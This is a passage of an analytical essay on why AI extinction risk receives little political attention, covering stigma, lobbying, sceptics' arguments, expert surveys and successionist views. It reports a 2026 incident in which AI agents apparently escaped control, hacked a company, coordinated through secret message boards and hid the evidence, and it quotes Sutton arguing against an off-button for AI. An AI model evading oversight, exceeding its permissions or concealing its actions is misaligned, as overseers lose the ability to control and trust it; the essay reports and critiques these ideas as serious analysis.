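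The effect is also tiny unless people expect a high risk. The median American in the study by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, or about 0.05% a year, which would lower the weight of a benefit 30 years away by only 1.5%. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by far more, about 33% a year on average. They also observe that governments now behave as if the risk were close to zero, and if so, the risk can't yet have made governments more impatient. The model is therefore more useful as a warning about what might happen if people took extinction seriously than as an explanation of why they haven't.

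### The cost of sounding like a film

Colleagues can laugh off the idea of an AI takeover without arguing against it, because they know it as a film plot. PauseAI notes that people laughed on camera the first time someone raised the subject at the White House. It also quotes the computer scientist Jeff Clune, who said, "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried." Politicians also have reason to avoid discussing AI in public, because it is technical and they may get something wrong.

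One policy specialist told Nathan and Hyams that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and strikes them as "too far out", and suggested calling it "tail end risk mitigation". Another hoped that within three to five years they could tell a four-star general they worked on existential risk without being looked at like "a doomsday prepper". The interviews took place in late 2019 and 2020, well before the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement.

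Stigma can also hide attention instead of preventing it. One interviewee had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to change a few words in a directive, which released a significant amount of money for research on the ethics of one such risk. According to the interviewee, the member neither understood the issue nor cared about it. A count of speeches that mention extinction would miss such work. If officials often use duller names for the subject, the policy agenda has probably included more of it than outsiders could see.

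The stigma seems to have weakened by 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes an April roundtable that "took a turn toward the existential", where House subcommittee members from both parties discussed their worries about AI. But those worries included chatbots handling sensitive government data, fake pornography, and AI systems that might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill, all of which a politician can raise without seeming to talk about science fiction.

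Researchers may also keep quiet because they avoid thinking about the danger, even if they don't fear ridicule. Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, interviewed 15 researchers in AI and biotechnology, most of them in the United States. A senior AI researcher wanted to build technology and not think about policy, finding it "boring and distressing". A computer scientist said that colleagues know someone will have to build institutions to control what they make, but assume this is "somebody else's job". Bengio, quoted by PauseAI on why he took so long to worry, said it is hard on the ego to accept that one's life's work might be dangerous.

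Editors are harder to assess. The news studies by Allaham and colleagues show how often outlets published stories about extinction, but not how many stories editors turned down or why. The published record looks the same whether an editor rejects such a story for fear of looking foolish or because they think it is wrong.

### Private worry and public silence

People often judge what others think by what they say, and this can keep a whole group silent. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that the others don't. Suppose 60 out of 100 legislators worry about AI, but each of them thinks only 10 do. If each will speak up only when they believe at least 20 others agree, nobody speaks, and they all take the silence as evidence that few others are worried. An anonymous poll that revealed the true number could end the silence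 at once.

The best-known research on it is about drinking. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller surveyed students at Princeton University in the early 1990s, and *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises three of their studies, with 468 participants in all. In one, 132 students rated how comfortable they and the average student were with campus drinking habits. They generally rated themselves as less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of the students as a whole. In another, 94 students gave their views on a ban on beer kegs. Those who thought their views differed from other students' were less willing to act and felt more alienated.

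*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reviews later studies that found the same pattern in opinions on climate policy and gender norms. In some of these cases, telling people what others really think quickly changed their behaviour, so this kind of silence can last for years and then end suddenly.

It is less clear whether this applies to AI. The 15 researchers whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed tended to present themselves as exceptions. They had detailed opinions on how to govern dangerous research and said most of their colleagues either had none or opposed any governance. If everyone in a field says this, many of them must be wrong. But people who agree to a long interview about catastrophic risk probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so these 15 may have been right.

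A better test is to ask researchers for their own opinions and their guesses about everyone else's. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) did this in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a May and June 2022 survey of 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced chatbots. Of these, 58% agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence and its risks should be a significant priority for the field. The respondents' guesses were similarly split, so they already knew the subject was controversial. Their guesses on other questions were far off. For example, only 17% thought that bigger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47%.

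The survey could therefore have detected pluralistic ignorance, but it found none about the importance of artificial general intelligence. 41% of respondents thought that governments should regulate the field. Respondents' guesses of that share were accurate on average, but 31% guessed that fewer than one in five would agree. Anyone in that group who favoured regulation would have had much more support than they thought.

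This evidence is limited. Only about 5% of eligible researchers took part, and over half of the respondents were American. Most used Twitter, where they would have seen colleagues arguing about AI. They knew their colleagues were divided, but that would not necessarily have made it less risky to take a side. In the same survey, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is a large minority, but a researcher who voiced this concern would still have been disagreeing with most of the field.

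By 2025, AI experts could easily admit to general concern, at least in a survey. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 77% of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 42% also agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43% thought that people overstate the catastrophic risks. Many experts who say little about extinction may simply think it unlikely or remote.

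### A campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI's campaign in Britain comes close to testing whether politicians stay silent because others do. The group asked legislators to support a statement that opens with the point that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that all the staffers and members of Parliament who saw a draft said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

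They were wrong. By May 2025 about one in three of the legislators she had met supported the statement, and by February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, it had over 100 supporters. The first ten were the hardest to get. Support then grew steadily to 40 or 50, when it started to spread from colleague to colleague and each new supporter took less effort to get. The numbers fit this account, because a third of the first 70 or so briefings would have produced about 25 supporters, and the next 70 would have had to produce over 75, more than one per briefing. Some legislators must have joined without a briefing, or after first holding back.

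We would expect this if legislators had been waiting for others to go first. But the briefings also taught them about AI, AI was improving, and more constituents were writing in, so it is unclear how much fear of ridicule, rather than lack of information, had kept them quiet. Lack of information also seems to have been a problem in Washington. García Martínez quotes a campaigner there who, in February 2025, met a member of Congress who didn't know that people can't simply read how a language model works.

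Signing also committed supporters to fairly little. The opening sentence reports what experts have said about extinction, so supporters don't have to predict it themselves, and the government had already promised the "binding regulation" that the statement calls for. The 100 or so supporters make up well under a tenth of the members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and three devolved legislatures. All the figures come from the campaign itself. Still, the staffers confidently predicted what politicians would dare to say, and they were badly wrong. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* adds that the group's work led to a series of hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament, so Britain may not be unusual.

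### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies have enough money to reward people for keeping quiet. According to figures García Martínez quotes from another campaigner, Amazon had 126 federal lobbyists in the United States in 2024, Alphabet had 90, Meta had 65 and OpenAI had 18. Most of these companies also lobby on matters such as tax and competition law, so the total of 299 is a poor measure of how much they lobby on AI. Several British legislators and their staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

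Spending on elections is better documented. In the United States, a super PAC is a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. The table combines figures from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

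| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Money raised, as reported before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores | Over $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

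Not all of this money went to campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that the money not be used for elections. Meta separately announced $65 million for state races, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. His case shows how donors could frighten other politicians. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the funds backed by OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen's firm aimed to block state rules on AI and punish the lawmakers who pushed for them. A state legislator who saw Bores lose after facing $8.1 million in hostile spending might well decide against writing a bill on AI.

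According to the Los Angeles Times, Leading the Future copied a strategy that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024 and planned advertisements that might not mention AI, focusing instead on subjects such as immigration and the economy. Donors can therefore punish a candidate for raising the dangers of AI without making voters think about AI. If the strategy works, politicians stop talking about those dangers and the public doesn't learn that there is an issue to discuss.

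But it probably did not work. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. After the primaries, both networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and campaign finance experts attributed this to the public's growing dislike of AI. In October, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Politicians had some reason to fear the industry's money early in 2026, but much less by November. In any case, Leading the Future was founded in August 2025, so its spending can't explain why politicians had ignored the subject for decades before that.

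### Executives who raise the alarm

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew attention to the danger of AI when they signed the extinction statement in 2023. This counts against the simplest commercial explanation, that companies hide the danger to protect their profits, as tobacco companies did. Some critics dismiss such warnings as marketing, but even if they are right, the warnings still publicized the danger.

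People can fear a technology and still build it. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 32% of the researchers who expected their field to do good in the future also thought that an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war was plausible. Executives may sincerely hold both views, and may also think that if they stopped, a less careful competitor would take their place. A company that stops alone bears the whole loss and hardly lowers the risk, and countries face the same problem.

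Commercial interest may influence what executives ask for more than whether they speak out. Calling extinction a global priority has almost no effect on a company's business, while a binding rule can delay its products. If so, we would expect executives to give general warnings but resist particular laws. OpenAI partly fits this pattern, since Altman signed the extinction statement and Brockman helped to fund the network opposing state regulation. But IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was also lobbying Congress to act. Anthropic fits badly because it paid for much of the campaign for stricter rules. It might gain from rules that hold its competitors to standards it already meets, but then its commercial interest would favour more attention to the danger.

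So companies' interests can't explain silence about extinction, because several of the most powerful companies have warned about it. Those interests could still explain why politicians have been slow to turn the warnings into law, and they may better explain the neglect of slow displacement. An executive who warns about a rogue system can present the company as careful enough to prevent one. That promise is harder to make about displacement, because when people lose their place in the economy to AI that does their work more cheaply, the product is doing what customers bought it for. Some executives have still warned of heavy job losses, but they have much less to gain from telling customers that the same process may eventually leave humans with no say in how the world is run.

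## The view that the inattention is justified

The explanations so far treat the lack of attention as a failure. Sceptics reply that voters who rank prices above extinction may have their priorities right. They claim that extinction by AI is too speculative to be a priority, that talking about it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, and that such talk benefits the companies selling AI. Sceptics often make these claims together, but each needs its own evidence, and a warning isn't false just because it benefits AI companies.

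### Checkpoints before extinction

Two months after industry leaders signed the extinction statement of May 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers published a detailed reply, *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. They accept that superintelligent AI could conceivably kill everyone, but think this is very unlikely and that people would see it coming.

Richards and colleagues reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian period, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped to kill three quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. One species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or altering its climate or habitat. They argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and cables,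 and a superintelligent system would have reason to keep its suppliers alive. That would change only if machines ran every mine, port, power station and chip factory by themselves. AI can't hunt people unless governments give it control of weapons of mass destruction, and its effect on the climate depends on what people choose to build.

Each of these changes would take a long time and be easy to notice, so Richards and colleagues call them checkpoints, where people could recognise the danger and step in. They also consider whether an AI system might trick people into making the changes for it, and propose addressing this by working on existing scams and manipulation.

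This is a good argument against a sudden takeover, but it is weaker against slow displacement, which doesn't require anyone to be tricked. Managers who automate a port are passing a checkpoint, but they notice their lower costs rather than the checkpoint. A checkpoint protects people only if somebody is willing to stop there, and Kulveit and colleagues expect those who stop to lose out to their competitors.

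Even if voters are justified in seldom thinking about extinction, somebody has to watch for it. The argument therefore can't justify a legislature in which hardly anyone has heard how extinction might come about, which is roughly what García Martínez found in Britain in 2025.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made a related case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. They argue that how quickly organisations adopt a system matters more than what it can do in a laboratory, and that adoption is slow in dangerous fields. They expect this slow adoption to give people time to keep control. They also favour policies that make society more resilient whatever happens, arguing that nobody can estimate the probability of a takeover well enough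 to base drastic measures on it.

### The test of 2026

Both essays appeared before the summer of 2026. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* recounts how some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the company's control during a test in July and hacked the technology company Hugging Face. Independent researchers later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up, using secret message boards they had set up.

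Sceptics were not impressed. The technology writer Ed Zitron pointed out that OpenAI had been running a test of 869 hacking exercises. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* (2026), he objects to describing the agents as having "plans", because this makes badly programmed software sound like an unstoppable force and excuses the people who run it. The journalist Karl Bode wrote on the same day that there is no evidence of software about to gain human-level awareness and kill everyone. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he thinks the researchers were frightened when hacking software did what they had built it to do.

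Zitron's point about responsibility is fair, and it matters that the agents were doing hacking exercises. But OpenAI had not asked them to attack a real company or hide the evidence, so the incident was a small, temporary loss of control. Russell's argument does not depend on whether the agents were conscious.

It also exposes a gap in the argument from slow adoption. The agents did their damage during testing, before any customer used them, so slow adoption could not have prevented it. The argument from physical checkpoints was less affected, because the agents had no factories or weapons and depended on computers that people owned and maintained. The events of 2026 therefore weaken the case against loss of control much more than the case against extinction. Slow displacement is a separate concern, because it could happen even at the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

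### What AI researchers expect

Many AI researchers see some chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, which one might not expect if extinction were mere speculation. In the best-known evidence, from the autumn of 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction", was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, down from 48% a year earlier.

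According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, newspapers reported this as researchers believing there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. That suggests the researchers agreed, but their estimates varied widely. One in ten put the chance at 25% or more, while 42% put it below 5%. Most (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

The survey also asked about extinction more directly, in three versions that went to different researchers.

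| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than the broader outcome. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made the same mistake about Poland. The survey's report also mentions a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

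The researchers were poor at forecasting their own field too. They expected it to take another 22 years for AI to have an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, and the mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites a *Le Monde* headline from that month, "They have annihilated my field of research", in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* This mistake should worry sceptics more than it comforts them, since the technology arrived sooner than most experts expected.

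Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. But the participants were hardly alarmists, since about 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. 54% called the problem of machines that do what people ask for instead of what they want very important or among the most important in the field, but participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. This is close to the position of Richards and colleagues. However, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had.

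The 2023 figures are old by the field's standards, and newer ones are scarce. The *FAQ* of AI Impacts, which ran the survey, mentions a 2024 round with results "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* was still using the 2023 answers to represent human opinion in November 2026. It also asked 241 language models the survey's question, but their answers probably reflect published polls and their developers' choices, so they add little.

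The closest thing to a successor is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers smaller disasters. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in three rounds. If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical precautions, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. But a financial loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's yearly output, was enough to count as catastrophic. The study shows that experts expect serious trouble soon, but it doesn't show whether they expect extinction.

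*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading that research might make them worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read it, and a survey taken at a single time can't separate the two effects.

### How small is too small?

The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz is sceptical of forecasts of AI catastrophe because they vary so widely. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes two that Véliz compares. In 2023, nine expert forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. A group of 89 experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer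 to the truth, but says "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless".

These two groups disagree partly because they were predicting different events by different dates. The same is true of the alarming estimates that AI researchers have given more recently. Klainerman lists one of about 50% with no time limit, and another of 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Véliz is right that nobody knows the probability with any precision, but that doesn't justify treating it as zero.

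A small probability can still deserve attention. Even the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, which Véliz prefers, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among people alive today. It is also more than twice the upper limit on the chance of natural extinction, 0.15% per century. If the superforecasters are right, AI is a greater danger than asteroids, which undermines the comparison Richards and colleagues make between the two. Governments spend relatively little on asteroids because a large impact is so unlikely.

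The conclusion changes if the probability is much smaller. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the risk into four components. In a scenario meant to illustrate Yann LeCun's views, the first component has a probability of 50% and the others 1% each. If all four are needed for a catastrophe, the total is

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000005,

or one in two million. That is only 4,000 expected deaths, and a government could reasonably put malaria first. But the result is very sensitive to the guesses. If each 1% should have been 10%, the total rises a thousandfold, to one in 2,000, and the expected deaths to 4 million. Someone who is sure that extinction is negligible has to be sure of every one of these numbers.

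Richards and colleagues object that this reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so a one-in-a-trillion danger would count for as much as a one-in-ten danger and would outweigh every finite problem. They add that anyone who accepted this about AI would have to stop all AI research immediately, or even bomb data centres, and that few researchers want to do so.

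The objection does not apply to the calculation above, because 8 billion deaths are a finite loss and the result depends on the size of the probability. A real danger also does not justify every measure against it. A person can put the risk at 5% and still think that bombing data centres would do more harm than good.

The objection is stronger against arguments that count everyone who might ever live. Suppose humanity could have 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) descendants. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten billion would then save a million expected lives. Supporters of almost any project could claim that it does this, and opponents could claim that it raises the risk by the same amount. Nobody could check either claim, so the reasoning can justify supporting or opposing almost any project, depending on which claim someone thinks of first.

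Price wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* partly to answer a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about doomsday. Price's rule is that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone may disregard it. The rule needs some lower limit, because otherwise people would have to take even absurdly improbable failures seriously if they were bad enough. But few of the published estimates for AI are anywhere near as low as one in ten billion. Richards and colleagues do not dispute that some research on extinction is worthwhile, but they deny that it belongs beside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Whether they are right depends on the probability of extinction from AI, which researchers put anywhere from well below 1% to more than 50%.

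### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Many critics would object to talk of extinction even if its probability were not negligible, because it draws attention away from present harms. In a March 2023 letter, Musk and others called for a pause in AI development. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers on the harms of language models responded in a statement, quoted by Techdirt, that the letter dealt with hypothetical risks and ignored worker exploitation, mass data theft, the explosion of fake media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna later made a similar case in *Scientific American*. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), in *Expert Comment*, urged people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to concentrate on today's problems.

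Richards and colleagues explain how the displacement might work. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people tend to discuss what others are discussing. A remedy for one problem can also make others worse. Restricting the free release of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it would make the industry less transparent and help the largest companies keep their lead.

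Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in three online experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

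Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance alone, so the last column gives *p*-values adjusted for the number of tests. Values below 0.05 are conventionally significant.

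| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
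| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | -0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Only the impact rating in the second study fell, by 0.42 points. That drop just missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third study. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

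The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people less concerned about deepfakes or lost jobs. But the critics were mostly concerned about competition for news coverage, funding and political time. A participant can rate both kinds of harm as serious, whereas an editor has only one front page and a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on two problems. The participants also saw a handful of headlines just once, and a survey experiment can't show how weeks of heavy coverage affect newsrooms, budgets or parliamentary timetables.

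The record of 2023 offers some clues about whether attention to extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms. Interest in extinction rose sharply that spring, but President Biden's executive order on AI in October still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, a prominent campaigner against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept funding groups that work on present harms, and in November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. Google searches for the best-known critics of present harms stayed about level or rose. The clearest counterexample is the British government's AI summit that November, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction or loss of control. The organisers said other bodies were already handling issues such as bias.

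This does not rule out displacement. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing after ChatGPT, and funding for work on present harms might have grown faster without the talk of extinction. But extinction received little coverage that could have displaced other topics. Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in only about 7% of the articles on AI's negative effects up to October 2024.

September 2026 was a harder test, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for it. Zitron complained that the researcher whose resignation started that month's coverage never mentioned the suicides and shootings in which chatbots had played a part. The reports Zitron linked to on these cases came from CBS, the *Wall Street Journal*, the BBC and NPR, so large newsrooms had covered them, though perhaps less prominently than extinction.

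Even if concern about extinction were shown to draw attention away from present harms, that would not settle whether the attention was misplaced, which depends on how likely extinction is. If the chance is one in two million, every hour a legislature spends on it is probably wasted, but if it is 5%, moving some attention away from deepfakes would be sensible. The complaint about distraction therefore depends on the claim that the danger is too speculative. It applies much less to the gradual replacement of humans, because the critics already count job losses and concentrated power among present harms. Someone working on those problems would be working on the early stages of replacement, even if they didn't call it that.

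### Whether the warnings are marketing

The suspicion that warnings of doom help sell AI is at least as old as the extinction statement. The *Nature* editorial of June 2023, as quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argues that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial also argues that this image lets technology executives decide who counts as an expert. Griffin, in *That terrifying future threat posed by AI?*, says more bluntly that a company claiming its product might kill everyone is also advertising the product's power, and can then ask for money and looser rules to build a safe version.

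Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares this with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and agreed to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies do the opposite, drawing attention away from present problems by raising many possible future ones. Bode considers the press complicit because, in his view, its obsession with doomsday hides the fact that American regulators no longer work. He says the word "deregulation" hardly appeared in the September coverage.

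Such motives are plausible, but one would have to show that the warnings are insincere. The best evidence would be internal documents. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release papers showing that executives privately accepted what they denied in public. If AI executives were exaggerating, their private messages should be calmer than their speeches. Insiders' statements suggest the reverse. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, as saying that executives tone down their fears for the press and express them in private. Samuel Marks, who was still at Anthropic, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. These are public statements by people arguing for a position, so they are weaker evidence than a leaked memo would be.

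Another test of whether the warnings are only advertising is whether the people and companies giving them stand to lose anything. Geoffrey Hinton gave up a salary when he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. A company that was only advertising would avoid warnings that frighten customers or invite strict regulation. According to Zitron, the September warnings "got a little out of hand" and left many people really scared of AI. That would be a strange result for a campaign aimed at customers, though less strange for one aimed at investors.

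The companies' conduct is harder to interpret. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic, while stressing its safeguards, had refused to submit its latest model to the British government's AI Security Institute for testing before release. Altman and Musk both attended a meeting in North Carolina at which the US government urged other countries to regulate AI lightly, only weeks before they backed calls for a slowdown. This looks like hypocrisy, but a frightened executive who expects competitors to carry on might behave the same way. Véliz suggests that some executives may believe in the danger but expect their fortunes and bunkers to protect them. A company would give stronger evidence of sincerity by accepting binding limits on its own products before its competitors had to.

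The science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else. Companies may have exploited the idea, but they did not invent it. Ball also observes, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that Coxon's claims were nothing new, and mentions Hawking and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who were giving such warnings by 2014. Like them, Butler and Turing raised the idea without having any AI to sell.

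By October 2026, at least two of the early critics were using the warnings differently. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argued in *Expert Comment* that if AI companies say their own technology threatens humanity, the public that pays for it should demand more from them than promises of economic growth. This demand doesn't depend on whether the companies are sincere. If they believe what they say, they are knowingly endangering everyone, and if they don't, they are frightening people for profit.

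## The view that replacement would not be a disaster

Successionists think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity if the successors were worthy. They therefore have little reason to raise the alarm, even if they expect replacement to happen. The explanations so far assume that anyone who expected it would want to prevent it.

### From "Mind Children" to the worthy successor

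In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed a future in which machines replace humanity. He noted that humans inherit culture as well as genes, and store much of it outside their bodies in libraries and computers. Culture still needs people to keep it going, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without humans. The human race would then be "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

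His cheerfulness is easier to understand because he thought individuals could survive the change. He imagined a robot surgeon replacing a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time. The patient presses a button to compare each piece of the simulation with the original tissue, and by the time the skull is empty, the patient's mind is running in a machine. Leithauser (1989) pointed out in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, that individuals would then live for ever while humanity as a species vanished. People who doubt that a copy of a mind is the same person will find the prospect much grimmer.

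Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2025. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he considers it inevitable, partly because no government speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can make everyone stop. He also argued that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time.

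The first premise is the weakest, since countries sometimes hold back without a world government. No country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980, for example. The rest is close to Russell's gorilla argument, but Russell concludes that engineers should build machines that defer to people, while Sutton doesn't want them to defer. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, an extract from a *Wall Street Journal* essay, quotes Sutton comparing AI systems to children and asking whether any parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AI wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". The comparison with children supports him less than it seems to, because parents do restrain a child who is about to hurt someone.

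The views of Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, are known only through other people's accounts. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk gave a harsher account in court in April 2026. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he said that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page thought this would be fine as long as AI survived and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission and, as Fortune (2026) reported, traced the company's whole origin to that insult, so he had an interest in telling the story vividly. Tegmark's recollection supports Musk's account of Page's enthusiasm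 for digital life, but not his claim that Page would accept human extinction.

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, is the movement's current organiser. In *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Sutner quotes his definition of a "worthy successor" as an entity that exceeds all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and "(subsequently) moral value". Faggella expects humanity to fade out soon after AI matches people in every area, and hopes for "a nice way of bowing out". The word "subsequently" seems to make moral value a result of the other qualities, which is doubtful. Bacteria, for example, are much better at surviving than people are, but few people would say that this gives bacteria greater moral value.

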